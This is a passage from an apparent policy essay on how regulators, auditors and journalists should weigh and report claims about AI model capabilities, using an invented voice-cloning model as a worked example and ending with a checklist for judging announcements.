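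Audits may also look at the wrong things. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the campaign group Transparency Coalition, compares AI auditors to accounting firms that check safety procedures and legal compliance. The result of such a check doesn't necessarily show how dangerous a company's model is. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are also changing faster than auditors' methods. Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to each finding, so that it lapses when the company changes something the finding depended on.

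Support for audits is easy to overcount. The paper's dozens of contributors include Bengio, Bommasani and Casper, who each led other work on AI policy. Several other contributors work for organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models and could gain business from an audit requirement.

### What to publish with a measure

When officials and companies take a precaution, they should also publish what their own staff saw, what evidence they took from others, how likely the danger had to be before they would act, what would make them reverse the measure, and when they will review it.

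In an invented case, a model called Kestrel can copy people's voices, and a financial regulator worries that thieves will use it to fool banks that recognise customers by voice. A bad notice might read:

> We are today requiring banks to strengthen telephone security, in response to mounting evidence of Kestrel's unprecedented capabilities and in line with action by our international partners. The threat to customers is serious and growing. We will continue to monitor it closely.

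Every sentence of this could be defended, but a reader can't tell whether the regulator has tested anything. The "mounting evidence" might be one company trial, and the partners might have acted because of the same trial. A better notice would be longer:

> From 1 March, banks must add a second check before they approve a telephone payment on the strength of a customer's voice. On 9 and 10 February our staff used Kestrel to copy four colleagues' voices, and the copies passed the voice checks of two participating banks in 7 of 40 attempts. Each copy used three minutes of clear recording. We did not try shorter recordings or other banks. Kestrel's developer told us on 2 February that it had passed 31 of 100 checks in its own trial, but we have not seen the recordings. Two foreign regulators have issued warnings because of that trial, so we have not counted those warnings as further evidence.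 We know of no theft by this method. The second check will cost banks about €2 million a year. Widespread fraud of this kind could cost customers €40 million a year, and the check should prevent nearly all of it, so we would act on any probability above about 5 percent. We estimate the probability at 20 percent, so we think such fraud would probably not become widespread this year even without the rule. We will withdraw the rule if banks' systems reject at least 198 of 200 copied voices in our own test, and extend it to other services if we confirm a theft. The rule ends on 1 September unless we renew it.

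A reader of the second notice learns of one new root source, the 40 attempts, and learns not to count the developer's trial three times. After that, the rule itself gives her no further evidence about Kestrel. If the regulator doesn't want to publish numbers, it can state the threshold in words: "We would act even if we thought this unlikely, because the second check is a small burden."

AISI's post on Mythos Preview follows some of these practices. It listed what its simulated networks lacked and gave the computing budget for each attempt. It also noted that the model was still improving at that limit, so the results may understate its ability. The post advised organisations to install updates, control access and keep logs, but that advice is good whatever Mythos can do, so it isn't evidence about the model.

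Writing such a notice takes staff time, and a bank's lawyers may quote the 20 percent figure in court. The practice fails if officials paste the same paragraphs into every notice, or if they decide first and then choose a threshold that makes the decision look reasonable. Agreeing on the threshold before the test results arrive makes it harder to choose one to fit the decision.

Urgent action doesn't have to wait for all this. An official can start with a short notice that takes two minutes to write: "We have tested nothing ourselves. We are relying on a call from the company this morning and will publish more by Friday." Officials can also admit that evidence is missing without delaying action. Casper and colleagues recall that the space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful launches before the 1986 disaster, so a clean record can be a poor reason to hold back. But an emergency measure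 should have an early end date, because officials busy with the next emergency may never complete the notice.

A harder objection is that people may ignore a precaution if the regulator admits that the risk is probably not real. In the mobile phone experiments, telling people that a precaution did not rest on proof of harm did not reduce their worry, so candour does not necessarily make people complacent. But those experiments measured worry rather than compliance, and a bank that has to pay for a second check has more reason to look for excuses. This is less of a problem with binding rules, which apply whatever a bank thinks the probability is. If the advice is voluntary, the regulator may lose some compliance and should explain why a 20 percent risk justifies spending €2 million. If it exaggerates the risk instead and nothing happens, banks have a reason to discount its next warning.

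### Reporting what someone has done

Journalists, advisers and anyone else who writes a summary should name the original source near the top and choose verbs carefully, because different verbs imply that different things happened.

| Wording | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| The agency is examining the claim | Someone at the agency has heard it |
| The agency has learned of a flaw from a company | The company has reported a flaw |
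| The agency could not rule the danger out | Its staff looked, and the result was inconclusive |
| The agency has found a flaw | Its own staff observed one |
| The agency has confirmed a flaw | Its staff checked or repeated someone else's finding |

A summary should also count the original pieces of evidence, not the statements based on them. "Three regulators have warned about Kestrel" is accurate but misleading if all three were responding to the same company trial. A better version is "Three regulators have warned about Kestrel because of one company trial, and one of them has since run its own." A reporter with anonymous sources can show that they share evidence without exposing them, for instance by writing that two officials had attended the same briefing. If the original evidence later turns out to be wrong, the reporter should correct every story that relied on it, including stories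 about other people's reactions.

Naming the root source of a warning takes a phone call or two and often means a less exciting headline. The source usually gets lost when someone else writes the headline, or when the next writer shortens the sentence and cuts it. Putting the source in the same clause as the warning makes it harder to drop.

### When the evidence has to stay secret

Some details would help attackers, so officials and companies can't publish everything. They can still give outsiders something better than a request for trust.

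| Approach | What outsiders gain | Main way of failing |
|---|---|---|
| A panel of experts sees the evidence and publishes a verdict | A check by people other than the discoverer | The owner of the secret chooses the panel or withholds material |
| The owner tells those who must make repairs first and publishes the rest later | Eventually, the chance to check everything | The publication date keeps slipping |
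| Officials state which systems are affected but not how an attack works | Quick, practical advice | Specialists work out the method, or the wording is too vague to check |

A panel is the best choice when people have to make expensive decisions before publication. The cryptographers' review group reviewed papers shortly before they became public, and a similar group could examine a secret finding under a confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of an audit team could inspect the most sensitive material on the company's premises, and that regulators could in some cases receive the full report while the public gets a shorter one. The panel should disclose who appointed it, what it asked to see and what the owner refused.

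Staged disclosure eventually provides the strongest evidence, because anyone can check the finding once it is public. Until then, outsiders have only the owner's promise. The owner should state at the start when it will publish and who can postpone publication. Hashes like those Anthropic published in April can show that the owner did not change its account in the meantime.

A statement of scope is the quickest option and the easiest to combine with the other two, but the worry about helping attackers is also most justified here. An attacker can learn where to look from a list of methods to replace, as Valsorda's reading of the NSA's advisory showed, and even confirming that a weakness exists will encourage others to search for it. Officials may therefore be right to delay such a statement. Once they have announced a weakness, though, saying whether they checked it themselves or are relying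 on a company's word gives attackers little help, and careful readers often need to know this most.

### Judging a new announcement within an hour

1. Write the claim in one sentence, with the model, the ability, the conditions and the date. (5 minutes)
2. Read the original announcement instead of a report about it, and copy out its main verb. (10 minutes)
3. Note what the announcer's own staff saw, and under what conditions. If the announcement doesn't mention anything, write "nothing stated". (10 minutes)
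4. Find out who informed the announcer, and when. Cross out any source you have already counted. (10 minutes)
5. Guess in how many of 100 such cases the announcer would have done the same if the claim were true, and in how many if it were false. If the two numbers are close, barely change your estimate. (10 minutes)
6. Look for one test by somebody else. Check who provided the access and the money, and who could have stopped publication. (10 minutes)
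7. Write down your new estimate, or two estimates if you can't tell whether a source is separate. Add what would change your mind and a date to look again. (5 minutes)
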